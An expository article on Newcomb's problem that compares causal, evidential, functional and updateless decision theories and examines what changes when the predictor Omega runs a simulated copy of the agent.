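# Newcomb's problem and other Omega thought experiments when the agent can be simulated or copied

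## Newcomb's problem, Omega, and what the test measures

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. The agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and it keeps whatever is inside. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the agent's choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast, and nothing it does now can change what the boxes hold.

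William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore Radiation Laboratories in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it in 1963 from a mutual friend, Martin David Kruskal of Princeton, at a cocktail party he later called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in the 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", where he remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

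The name Omega comes from internet forums. In the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, on the site Read the Sequences, the predictor is a superintelligence from another galaxy, "whom we shall call Omega". It has been right on all 100 observed occasions and flies off before the agent chooses. Forum writers kept the name and added the conventions that Omega describes its set-up truthfully, uses neither time travel nor mind control, and meets each person only once, so nobody has a reason to build a reputation. Academic philosophers mostly call the same figure "the predictor".

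### The case for two boxes and the case for one

Four combinations of forecast and choice are possible.

| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Omega has already made its prediction, so the agent's act cannot change it. Let p be the agent's degree of belief that Omega predicted one-boxing. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, or p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is exactly $1,000 more whatever p is. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument because one act does better than the other in every possible state of the world, and the act cannot influence which state is actual.

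Evidential decision theory (EDT) has a different rule: choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on your performing it. An EDT agent asks, in effect, which act it would be gladdest to learn that it had performed. Now Omega's accuracy matters. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, writes R for the probability that the prediction is correct, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. The two values are

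- one-boxing: R × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

With R = 0.9, one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin flip is enough. At 51% accuracy, one-boxing is worth $510,000 and two-boxing $491,000, so the EDT agent one-boxes, giving up the visible $1,000.

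Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, had already published a more general form of the threshold, in which Omega's accuracy can differ between one-boxers and two-boxers. Let a be the agent's degree of belief that Omega predicted correctly given that the agent one-boxes, and b the same given that it two-boxes. EDT favours one-boxing when the average of a and b exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With the usual payoffs, r is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005. If the large prize were ten times the small one, the threshold would be 0.55.

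The average of a and b matters because overall accuracy can mislead. Suppose Omega predicts "two boxes" for everybody. If 99% of people two-box, it is right 99% of the time. But a is 0 and b is 1, so their average is 0.5. The opaque box is always empty, and an EDT agent who knows this takes both boxes. Neal traces this kind of objection to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held in 1975 that the problem has no determinate solution if all we know is that Omega is usually right. The natural fix, which Neal uses, is to stipulate that Omega is accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers.

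Nozick did not expect a conflict at low accuracy. He thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be correct, and he presumed that "each of us" would take both boxes if it were right 60% of the time. Neal doubts that everyone would, but the two rules disagree at every accuracy above 0.5005, whatever people would choose.

Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, retell the case that led Nozick to distrust EDT's simple calculation. Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who did not. The disease comes with a genetic tendency towards academic life. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but choosing academia would be evidence that Stu is his father and that he will get the disease. Nozick thought it would be wild for Joe to choose athletics for that reason, since no career can change who his father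 is. Two-boxers hold that Newcomb's problem has the same structure, because the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box but cannot change it.

### Two further rules

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) more recently. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) defines an FDT agent as one that treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. The agent chooses as if it were fixing that output everywhere the function runs. The Alignment Forum's entry *Newcomb's Problem* explains that, for this family of theories, the output of the agent's algorithm bears on both Omega's prediction and which boxes the agent takes. The opaque box is full if the output is "one box" and empty if it is "two boxes", so the FDT agent one-boxes, without treating correlations like Joe's as reasons for action.

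The fourth standard is what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier point, before it faced the boxes (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer 2024, *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*). The plan with the highest expected value from that earlier point is the ex ante optimal policy, and updateless decision theory is the view that an agent should carry it out. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to one-box. With a predictor that is only 75% accurate, one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000.

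Cooper and colleagues use an evidential notion of the best plan, but they point out that a causal planner's answer depends on when it plans and how the predictor works. If the predictor read the agent's DNA at birth, any plan made after birth comes too late to affect the prediction, so a CDT agent would still plan to take both boxes.

Here is how the four standards fare against a predictor that is right 90% of the time, with the ex ante plan judged evidentially.

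| Rule | What the agent asks | Choice | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | What will my act cause? | Both boxes | $101,000 |
| EDT | What does my act indicate? | One box | $900,000 |
| FDT | Which output of my procedure is best? | One box | $900,000 |
| Ex ante policy | What would I have planned beforehand? | One box | $900,000 |

Newcomb's problem therefore separates CDT from the other three theories, but separating those three from each other requires different offers from Omega.

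### The form of the test

The last table treats the problem as a test with a fixed form that takes a decision procedure as its input. Omega examines an agent that uses this procedure and makes a prediction that depends on the procedure. The agent then runs the procedure, acts, and collects its winnings. We then repeat the test with a different procedure, holding everything else fixed, and compare the winnings.

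In an ordinary decision problem, an agent's decision procedure affects the payoff only through the act it selects, just as a chess player's method affects the game only through the moves it picks. In Omega's offers, the procedure also affects the payoff by shaping Omega's prediction. At the moment of choice, a CDT agent considers only the effect of its act, while a comparison of agents' winnings reflects both effects.

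Most of the problem's detailed conditions, which Neal sets out, exist to keep other factors from affecting this comparison. The agent cares only about its own money in this one episode. It has ample time to think after the boxes are filled, because earlier thinking could causally influence the prediction. It knows nothing that would reveal the prediction. The participants must not all be ideally rational, since they would then all choose alike and prediction would be trivial. Neal suggests that much of the predictor's skill lies in foreseeing which method of deciding each person will use.

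Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to decide by something like a coin toss. Neal considers this rule unmotivated and compares it to penalising anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. The rule makes little difference to the standard problem, because neither CDT nor EDT gives the agent a reason to toss a coin.

Defenders of CDT accept that an agent should bind itself to one-boxing if it can do so before Omega examines it, because the binding causes Omega to fill the box. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) uses this to distinguish Newcomb's problem from cases like Joe's. A causal reasoner gains by resolving in advance to one-box, but would gain nothing by resolving in advance to become an athlete, because his resolutions don't affect whether he has the gene. Yudkowsky's earlier essay concluded that a two-boxing AI that expected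 to meet Omega and could rewrite its own code would turn itself into a one-boxer.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers often argue that a rule is bad if it foreseeably leaves its followers poor, and that two-boxing does this because two-boxers get thousands while one-boxers get millions.

The classic reply comes from David Lewis's 1981 paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. Lewis, a two-boxer, argued that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million. When they chose, there was no million to be had, and "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He borrowed the moral from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early defenders of CDT, who said that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrationality will be richly rewarded. The payoffs therefore reflect the rewarder's policy and don't show which choice is rational.

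Lewis concluded that one-boxers do not have to accept this moral. He imagined a predictor who leaves the million exactly when he foresees the choice that is irrational by the standard of EDT. If that choice is one-boxing, predicted one-boxers find the million, so one-boxing is excellent news and therefore rational by EDT. If it is two-boxing, the same reasoning makes two-boxing rational. If the two acts tie, the predictor never leaves the million, so two-boxing is better by the sure $1,000 and the acts do not tie. Every case leads to a contradiction, so no such predictor can exist. By EDT's standard, then, irrationality can be richly rewarded only by surprise. Each side can consistently keep its own interpretation of the winnings, and Lewis called the dispute a standoff.

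In a 1999 book that Yudkowsky quotes at length on Read the Sequences, James Joyce presents the two-boxer's reply as a conversation between Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it. Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were the type to refuse it. Rachel admits that she does, but says she envies Irene's situation, in which a million dollars was waiting. Rachel argues that taking the $1,000 was the only reasonable choice in her own situation because it was the most she could get.

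Yudkowsky answers that Omega does not reward irrationality, because it pays everyone it expects to take one box, however they arrive at that choice. A different being might pay people for carrying a certain gene, or for picking an option because it comes last in the alphabet, and pay nothing to someone who picks the same option for another reason. Doing badly under such a being would not count against anyone's reasoning. But Rachel could have had Irene's million by choosing as Irene does, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody should claim to be more rational than someone else while envying only that person's choice.

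This refutes the charge that Omega favours some methods of reasoning over others. It is less effective against Lewis, who did not rely on that charge. He argued that the agent had no control over the contents of the box at the time of choosing. Chloe, the two-boxer in the dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, makes the same point when she tells her one-boxing rival that the comparison is unfair because "you had more money in front of you". She then brings up a version of the game in which both boxes are transparent, which is a good objection to EDT in particular. Neal notes that defenders of both EDT and CDT widely regard two-boxing as rational once the agent can see what is in the boxes. Yet an accurate predictor will have left little for people who reason that way, and an agent disposed to leave the visible thousand would usually find a million beside it. A defender of EDT who uses the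 argument from riches in the original problem needs to answer the same argument here.

Intuitions about particular cases do not settle the dispute either. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) presents a short play with two matched scenes. In the first, Professor Causey keeps sticking his finger into electrical outlets that scan whoever approaches and predict whether that person will touch them. If an outlet predicts a touch, it shocks anyone who touches it and gives a slightly worse remote shock to anyone who refrains. If it predicts no touch, it shocks no one and plays a pleasant melody if touched. Touching is better whichever prediction was made, so Causey touches the outlets and is shocked every time, while passers-by walk on unharmed. In the second scene, Professor Evidentia aims a stun gun at a visitor, intending to fire it for the visitor's own good. A week ago, a device predicted whether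 she would shoot, and if it predicted that she would not, it gave the visitor twenty shocks that week. Shooting now is therefore evidence that the visitor was spared, and Evidentia covers her ears to avoid hearing what actually happened.

Both professors look mad, and their situations have the same structure, so anyone who condemns Causey for ignoring the evidence should approve of Evidentia, and vice versa. Elga concludes that our intuitions are wrong about at least one of the scenes, and that each camp should explain why the other's cases are so tempting. *Richness and rationality* similarly concludes that the argument from riches does not settle whether CDT is an adequate theory.

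All parties agree that agents with one-boxing procedures leave richer, and a CDT agent would pay to install such a procedure if it could do so before Omega looks. So it is uncontroversial that the test measures how well a procedure does when others can foresee what it will do. Fifty-seven years of argument have not resolved whether the procedure that earns the most also picks out the rational act once the boxes are closed.

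### How Omega predicts

Nozick's version requires only that the agent have "enormous confidence" in the predictor, and leaves the method of prediction unspecified. Lewis went further in his 1979 paper, arguing that the prediction need not come before the choice, and that nobody need believe it or even make it. The million need only depend on some process that could warrant a prediction and that the agent's act cannot affect.

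Omega could make its predictions in many ways, the crudest of which is statistical. It could sort people by age, schooling and medical history and predict that each person will do what most of their group has done. Neal argues that present-day researchers with ample money and few ethical scruples could run such a scheme accurately enough for EDT and CDT to conflict. The scheme fails if the agent can work out the prediction for its own group. In an example Neal takes from Viger, Hefer and Viger, an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is one, and she knows that nearly all such students two-box, so she can infer before deciding that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no new evidence about the box, so an EDT agent in her place takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would.

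A subtler Omega uses an interview or a brain scan to judge what sort of reasoner the agent is, then predicts what that sort of reasoner does. Or it could run a copy of the agent. Lewis called simulation the potentially predictive process "par excellence". Omega would put a replica of the agent in a replica of the agent's predicament and watch whether it takes the thousand. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus. It need not be a good one, because the problem requires so little predictive accuracy. Even another person in a similar position will do, which is how Lewis concluded that the Prisoners' Dilemma is a Newcomb problem.

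These versions share one payoff table, but the right choice may differ between them. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew their choice had no causal effect on the contents, and only the opaque box if they could not rule out an effect. An FDT agent considers whether the prediction depends on the output of its own decision function. A prediction made by running a model of its reasoning clearly does, but one based on its college major may not, in which case the FDT agent arguably has the same reason as the CDT agent to take both boxes.

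Omega's prediction method matters most when Omega runs a copy detailed enough to deliberate as the agent does. Neal recommends taking both boxes against a statistical predictor, but only one box in this case. His argument is causal. The agent cannot tell whether it is the person or the copy, and if it is the copy, choosing only the opaque box causes that box to be filled. Some forum writers rule out this reasoning by stipulating that Omega's models have no experiences, a condition that is not part of Nozick's problem.

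## When the predictor runs a copy of you

Suppose Omega scans an agent's brain, runs a copy of the agent on a computer, and fills the opaque box only if the copy takes only that box. The copy sees two simulated boxes, remembers the agent's life up to the scan, and considers the same arguments for taking one box or both. An agent considering those arguments therefore can't tell whether it is the original or the copy, whose choice determines whether Omega fills the box.

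Several people came to this idea independently. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published it on his blog in November 2005, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. The statistician Radford Neal gave his own version in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), two decades after the journal *Mind* had rejected a paper of his on the subject. A mathematics student later arrived at it in the forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*. David Lewis had come very close in 1979 with his remark about replicas, but he did not ask whether he might be the replica, an omission that Neal finds strange.

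### Why accurate prediction may need a copy

Neal argues that a predictor that is right 9,999 times in 10,000 has to succeed even with people who find the choice difficult. Small events can tip such people either way, such as a memory surfacing or a pencil lead breaking in the middle of a calculation. Statistics about other people are little help, because nobody else has the same brain and memories. Neal concludes that Omega would have to measure the agent's brain in great detail and simulate the agent's thoughts, along with the room where the agent sits. The simulation would run faster than real life, so that Omega could fill the boxes before the original began to deliberate.

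Aaronson's version of the argument relies on the agent's freedom to choose for any reason. In his blog post, someone standing in front of the boxes remembers a camp counsellor who once scolded him for hiding candy. He counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Omega must foresee this whole train of thought to predict the choice. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, calls the prediction problem "you-complete", by analogy with computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it is enough to solve every other problem in the class. Anything that reliably predicts how many boxes you will take could also predict everything else about you, and Aaronson counts it as a second instance of you.

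Readers of the blog post doubted this. One, Wolfgang, pointed out that Omega only has to predict a single choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Another thought it unreasonable to assume that people, with their limited computing power, can make a decision depend on any aspect of their experience. Aaronson then narrowed his claim, saying that Omega must reproduce whatever might affect the choice, and so creates another instance of you at least for the moment of choosing.

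Wolfgang also objected that if Aaronson's argument became famous, Omega could use a short interview to check whether a person knew and accepted it. Such a person will take one box, so Omega could predict the choice without a simulation. The more firmly an agent follows the argument, the less reason Omega has to run a copy of that agent. An agent who wants to rely on the argument therefore needs some independent reason to think that Omega uses copies. Neal provides one by stipulating that his agent either knows Omega's method or infers it from a predictive record too good to explain in any other way.

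### The calculation

Neal's 2026 paper works through the case with one original and one copy. The agent can't tell which it is, so its self-locating credence (how strongly it believes it is a particular one of them) is 1/2 for each. It cares about what the original receives, even if it is the copy. The table gives the original's winnings in the four possible situations.

| | You are the original; the copy takes one | You are the original; the copy takes both | You are the copy; the original takes one | You are the copy; the original takes both |
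|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

In the standard problem, two-boxing was better in every possible state of the world. Here it is better only if you are the original, so CDT has to weigh the two possibilities:

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

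CDT therefore recommends one box. Omega's accuracy R does not appear in the sum, because the gain from one-boxing is the same whatever the other individual does.

The agent's credence that it is the copy, c, could be much lower than 1/2 without changing the recommendation. CDT favours one-boxing when c × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − c) × $1,000, which is true when c is greater than 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. At a credence of 1%, the expected payoff of one-boxing is $9,010 higher than that of two-boxing.

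This low threshold somewhat weakens Wolfgang's objection. Suppose an agent thinks there is only a 1% chance that Omega uses a copy, and a 50% chance that the agent itself is the copy if Omega does. Its credence in being the copy is then 0.5%, about five times the threshold, and its expected payoff is $4,005 higher from one-boxing than from two-boxing.

EDT needs the accuracy R as well, because under this rule the agent's choice is evidence about what the other individual chooses. If you take one box, the other also does so with probability R, and likewise for two boxes. The expected winnings of the original are then

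- one-boxing: R × $1,000,000 + ½(1 − R) × $1,001,000
- two-boxing: R × $1,000 + ½(1 − R) × $1,001,000

The second terms cancel, leaving a difference of $999,000 × R. If the copy is nearly perfect, the advantage of one-boxing under EDT is almost $999,000, twice the CDT figure.

The two figures differ because two individuals are making this decision. CDT counts only the effect of one individual's choice, which is worth $499,500 on average. If both one-box rather than two-box, the original gains twice that. EDT also treats your choice as evidence about the other's. The other one-boxes with probability R if you one-box and 1 − R if you two-box, a difference of 2R − 1, and the other's one-boxing is also worth $499,500 on average. Adding (2R − 1) × $499,500 to the CDT figure gives the EDT figure, $999,000 × R. If R were 1/2, your choice would be no evidence about the other's, and the two figures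 would be equal.

### Is this still causal decision theory?

Some readers of the forum post thought the argument brings in backward causation, which CDT does not allow. Defenders of the argument answered by setting out the order of events. Omega scans the original and starts the copy. The copy chooses, Omega makes its prediction from that choice and fills the boxes, and the original chooses last. Of the two choices, only the copy's influences the prediction, and it does so by ordinary forward causation.

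Unusually, the agent doesn't know its own place in this sequence. A commenter on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* compares this to someone who knows from family lore that they descend from a famous person but not whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. CDT can handle this kind of uncertainty. The argument still works if the original and the copy are two people making two separate decisions.

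In his 2013 essay, Aaronson describes the original and the simulation as "tethered together", with common interests. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on the blog post, saw an ordinary conflict between what is best at different times: it is best to be a one-boxer until Omega collects its last data, and best to take both boxes afterwards. Aaronson replied that the problem is odd because the two moments are identical. Omega collects its data from the copy at the moment the copy chooses.

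Nozick strengthened the case for two boxes by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever the friend sees, he would want you to take both. In his 2006 paper, Neal argues that the friend's view is no longer a good reason to take both boxes if Omega predicts by running a copy of you. If you are the copy, the friend may not be there. If he is there and understands the situation, he will advise taking one box, since he has the same reason as you to wonder whether the boxes in front of him are real.

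### What the copy wants

So far the copy has had shared preferences, meaning that it values what the original receives. A copy with selfish preferences values only what it receives itself. Omega will presumably switch it off soon after it chooses, whichever choice it makes. Neal accepts that an agent with selfish preferences should decide as if it were certain to be the original, because if it is the copy, its choice affects nothing it cares about. CDT and EDT then disagree again. CDT recommends taking both boxes, however confident the agent is that it is the copy, and EDT recommends taking one box if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005.

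Neal thinks it would be bizarre for a copy not to care about the original, because its thoughts are almost identical to the original's and it is never sure that it isn't the original. He doubts that such indifference is coherent. He argues that who a person is changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about their exact present self would have no reason to care about their own future.

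An egoist can reply that the original does not continue the copy's life in the way my future self continues mine. The two share a past only up to the scan, so the original is something like the copy's twin, with the same memories up to that point. Caring about one's own future but not about one's twin may be unattractive, but it isn't obviously incoherent.

Still, the selfish-copy objection works only if the copy is almost completely indifferent to what the original receives. Suppose the copy values each dollar the original receives at s dollars of its own. If the agent has a credence of 1/2 that it is the copy, CDT favours one-boxing when s × $1,000,000 is greater than $1,000, which means s only has to be above 0.001, or a tenth of a cent per dollar.

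Some agents don't want the money for themselves. Neal's 2006 paper mentions a participant who always meant to give the winnings to a worthy cause, and who wants the cause to have a million dollars whether or not she hands it over herself. Aaronson assumes that the simulated you aims to maximise what the real you earns. The student's forum post makes the same assumption and admits that the theory may fail here, but adds that anyone designing an agent would probably want to build this concern in. The standard problem specifies that the agent cares only about its own money, but not whose money counts as the copy's own.

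### Omega's word and the copy's mind

By convention, Omega truthfully tells you that it has already made its prediction. It has not yet done so when the copy chooses, so one could conclude that anyone who hears this from Omega must be the original. Neal concedes that being unsure which one you are may break the rules, since participants are supposed to know what situation they are in. But he says that if the rules exclude this uncertainty, they also exclude a nearly perfect predictor, because only simulation could make predictions that accurate.

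Omega might also say "You are the original". If the agent believes this, its credence in being the copy falls to zero and CDT recommends taking both boxes. But a faithful simulation has to include everything the original will hear. If the copy hears the same sentence, Omega has told it something false, and hearing the sentence is no longer evidence of being the original. If only the original hears it, their situations differ, and a copy that understands the arrangement will realise from Omega's silence that it is the copy. It can then take one box for the original's sake. The original takes both and leaves with $1,001,000, and Omega's prediction is wrong. An Omega that gives this assurance only when it is true will therefore find it hard to predict well by running copies.

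Neal's argument also depends on functionalism, the view that having a mind comes from how a system's internal states work together, whatever the system is made of. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of a thinking person is conscious. Someone who rejects functionalism might say the simulation is a philosophical zombie, which behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. You would then know you are not the simulation, because you have experiences. Neal thinks such a case should be treated like prediction from statistics, where he recommends taking both boxes, though he does not argue for this.

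The zombie, however, will reason in the same words, conclude "I am conscious, so I must be the original", and take both boxes. An agent who two-boxes for this reason will therefore find the opaque box empty. Defenders of CDT will answer that the million was never there to take. But the example shows that the argument from consciousness confuses having the copy's experiences with sharing its reasoning. Only the reasoning affects Omega's prediction, and that is what an FDT agent considers, so it takes one box whether or not the copy is conscious.

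### Can Omega copy a brain?

Quantum mechanics puts a limit on copying. According to the no-cloning theorem, no physical procedure can take a system in an arbitrary quantum state and produce two systems in that same state. The proof is short. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, has a state of the form α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are numbers that fix the probabilities of measurement results. Two copies of it would be in the state

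(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

No device can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state, because quantum evolution is linear. A device that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly must turn α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩, which is different from two copies of the original state when α and β are both nonzero. Someone who knows how to prepare a state can prepare it again, but nobody can learn how to prepare an unknown state by measuring a single system.

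Omega therefore cannot reproduce every physical detail of a brain. Whether it can still predict a choice depends on how much the missing details matter. Aaronson thinks that the brain's computation and memory are almost certainly classical, because complicated quantum states would hardly survive in such a hot, wet place. But a single photon could shift a few molecules near a channel in a nerve cell, which could change whether the cell fires and eventually what the person decides. When the philosopher Mark Balaguer asked neuroscientists whether the apparent randomness in nerve cells comes from quantum effects, they said the answer was unknown or outside their field.

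Aaronson also leaves open whether a microscopic difference would take seconds, hours or days to grow large enough to change a decision. In Newcomb's problem, this timing could determine whether Omega can predict the agent's choice. If the growth takes days, Omega can scan the agent an hour before the choice without missing anything important.

Randomness alone would not defeat Omega. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability p, and Omega can work out p but not the result. Omega can then fill the box with probability p. In his blog post, Aaronson calculates that the agent's expected winnings are $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), so the agent does best by always taking one box. The no-cloning theorem is a more serious obstacle because it might keep Omega from learning even p.

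Neal accepts that a perfect simulation is impossible. He guesses that an advanced enough predictor could in principle create a conscious being very like the agent, but that for some people this being would quite often choose differently. This affects the argument less than one might expect, because CDT's figure of $499,500 does not depend on R. The copy need not choose as the original does, as long as the agent cannot tell which of the two it is. No-cloning is a bigger problem for the assumption that Omega is nearly infallible, which made a copy seem necessary.

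Aaronson would be glad if minds could not be copied, since he sees no other way to escape the puzzles that copies create, but he warns that those puzzles are not evidence that copying is impossible. The quantum no-cloning theorem does not prevent copying if the agent is a program on a digital computer. Neal notes that Omega could then run an exact duplicate in the same artificial surroundings and predict the agent's choice perfectly, though he regards this as a different problem from the human one.

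### A predictor that runs no copy

The predictor Neal considers realistic uses statistics on what others in the agent's group have done and runs no simulation. Collecting the data would take some deceit, because people's answers to hypothetical questions may not match what they do with real money. The researchers would tell a sample of people that the predictor already has some accuracy R, fake the evidence for it, and record their choices. If the data did not support that accuracy, they would try again with a lower figure until the predictor could achieve the accuracy they claimed. Later participants would then have a true belief about R.

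The closest thing to a real trial that Neal discusses is an experiment published in 1992 by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. No such program existed, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule in the data that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky tested the rule on the same 40 people they had used to choose it.

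One of his numerical examples shows how such a predictor works. Group A is 80% of the population, and 5% of its members take one box. Group B is the other 20%, and 55% of its members do. If the predictor assumes that each person will choose what most of their group chooses, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate for both, it predicts one-boxing for everyone in group B and a random 13.9% of group A, which makes it right 77% of the time.

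| | Chance that the opaque box is full | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 13.9% | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Group B | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 31.1% | about $770,000 | about $231,000 |

One-boxers are far richer overall because most of them belong to group B, but choosing one box does not move anyone into group B. Within each group, two-boxers get $1,000 more.

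Neal argues for taking both boxes here through a series of cases. The first, the smoking lesion, has the same structure as Joe's choice of career: a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke. Defenders of EDT can agree, because the person's desire to smoke already shows that she probably has the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence of it. Neal then changes the case so that everyone wants to smoke and the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. Now only the choice itself is evidence of the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining, but Neal still thinks that people should smoke.

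In an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the predictor makes one prediction for the whole population, based on what the majority would do. Participants know the size of the majority, say 80%, but not which option it chooses. Someone who sees herself as typical should be 80% confident that most people choose as she does, so EDT recommends one box. But everyone finds the same thing in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. In this version, the "why aren't you rich?" argument, usually made against two-boxers, supports two-boxing.

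A one-boxer can reply that the last case leaves out what makes one-boxing attractive. In the standard problem, people who take one box end up with more money, and the agent has no reason to think she is an exception. She doesn't know which group she is in, and her choice is her best evidence about it. Two-boxers in her group get $1,000 more than one-boxers in it, but knowing this doesn't help her work out which group she is in.

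John Pollock tried to block this reply with a story in which a single gene explains the predictor's success. A participant can take a test that shows which variant she has, and hence what is in the box. Pollock claims that she should take both boxes whichever result she gets, so she should take both without the test and shouldn't pay $500 for it. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, answers that the test changes her problem, because her choice is a sign of what is in the box only until she learns the result. She can consistently take one box without the test and both after it, and to assume otherwise begs the question against EDT.

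Ahmed's reply is consistent, and Neal's examples will not persuade someone who accepts it. But it commits the one-boxer to an unusual position: she would take both boxes whatever she learned about her group, yet she takes one while she remains ignorant. For an agent who may be Omega's copy, by contrast, CDT's recommendation depends on what the agent learns. CDT would recommend both boxes if the agent learned that it was the original, and one box if it learned that it was the copy and cared about the original. Because a million dollars is at stake if it is the copy and a thousand if it is the original, CDT recommends one box until the agent finds out.

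## Choosing one output for every copy

An agent that takes one box because it might be Omega's copy is reasoning about which individual it is. On a rival account, the agent can set that question aside and ask which conclusion would be best, since the original and the copy will reach the same conclusion if they go through the same reasoning.

The philosopher Leslie (1991) imagined a person with an exact double in the other half of the universe. If the person throws a stone, that makes it certain that the double will throw one too, although it doesn't cause him to. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as real causation for getting things done. For example, someone who wants a bird killed in the other half only has to throw a stone the right way in this one.

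In *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher linked Newcomb's problem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. In his view, your cooperation can entail the other player's even though you cannot cause it. In his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he argued that choice is possible in a deterministic world. A machine that compares what would happen under each of its possible acts will achieve more of its goals than one that doesn't, even if physics settles in advance which act it picks.

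Yudkowsky built the idea into a formal method in 2010, treating a decision as the output of an abstract computation that several physical processes can share. FDT grew out of that work and updateless decision theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* presented it to philosophers (Soares and Levinstein 2017), and a later version appeared in The Journal of Philosophy (Levinstein and Soares 2020). A journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's own paper after a referee recommended major revisions. That referee, who thinks the theory is wrong, wrote the blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*.

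### The steps of the calculation

CDT, EDT and FDT all tell an agent to choose the act with the highest expected value. They differ in how the agent should imagine performing each act. In the notation of *Functional Decision Theory*, slightly simplified, with V for the payoff, E for its expected value and F for the output of the agent's decision function, the agent chooses the act a that maximises

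- EDT: E(V | Act = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a))
- FDT: E(V | do(F = a))

The operator "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on that variable, and leaves the rest unchanged. To use it, an agent needs a diagram of what depends on what. In a CDT agent's diagram, every arrow runs from cause to effect. An FDT agent adds arrows for what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. For example, if two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048, each display depends on the sum, although neither calculator affects the other.

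Against an Omega that is right 99% of the time, the FDT agent proceeds as follows.

1. It draws a diagram with F at the top, one arrow from F to its own act, and another from F to Omega's prediction, which determines what is in the box.
2. It sets F to "one box". Its body takes one box and the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
3. It sets F to "two boxes". The opaque box is now full with probability 0.01, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.
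4. It outputs "one box".

In steps 2 and 3, a CDT agent changes only its act. The probability that the box is full stays the same, so two-boxing yields $1,000 more.

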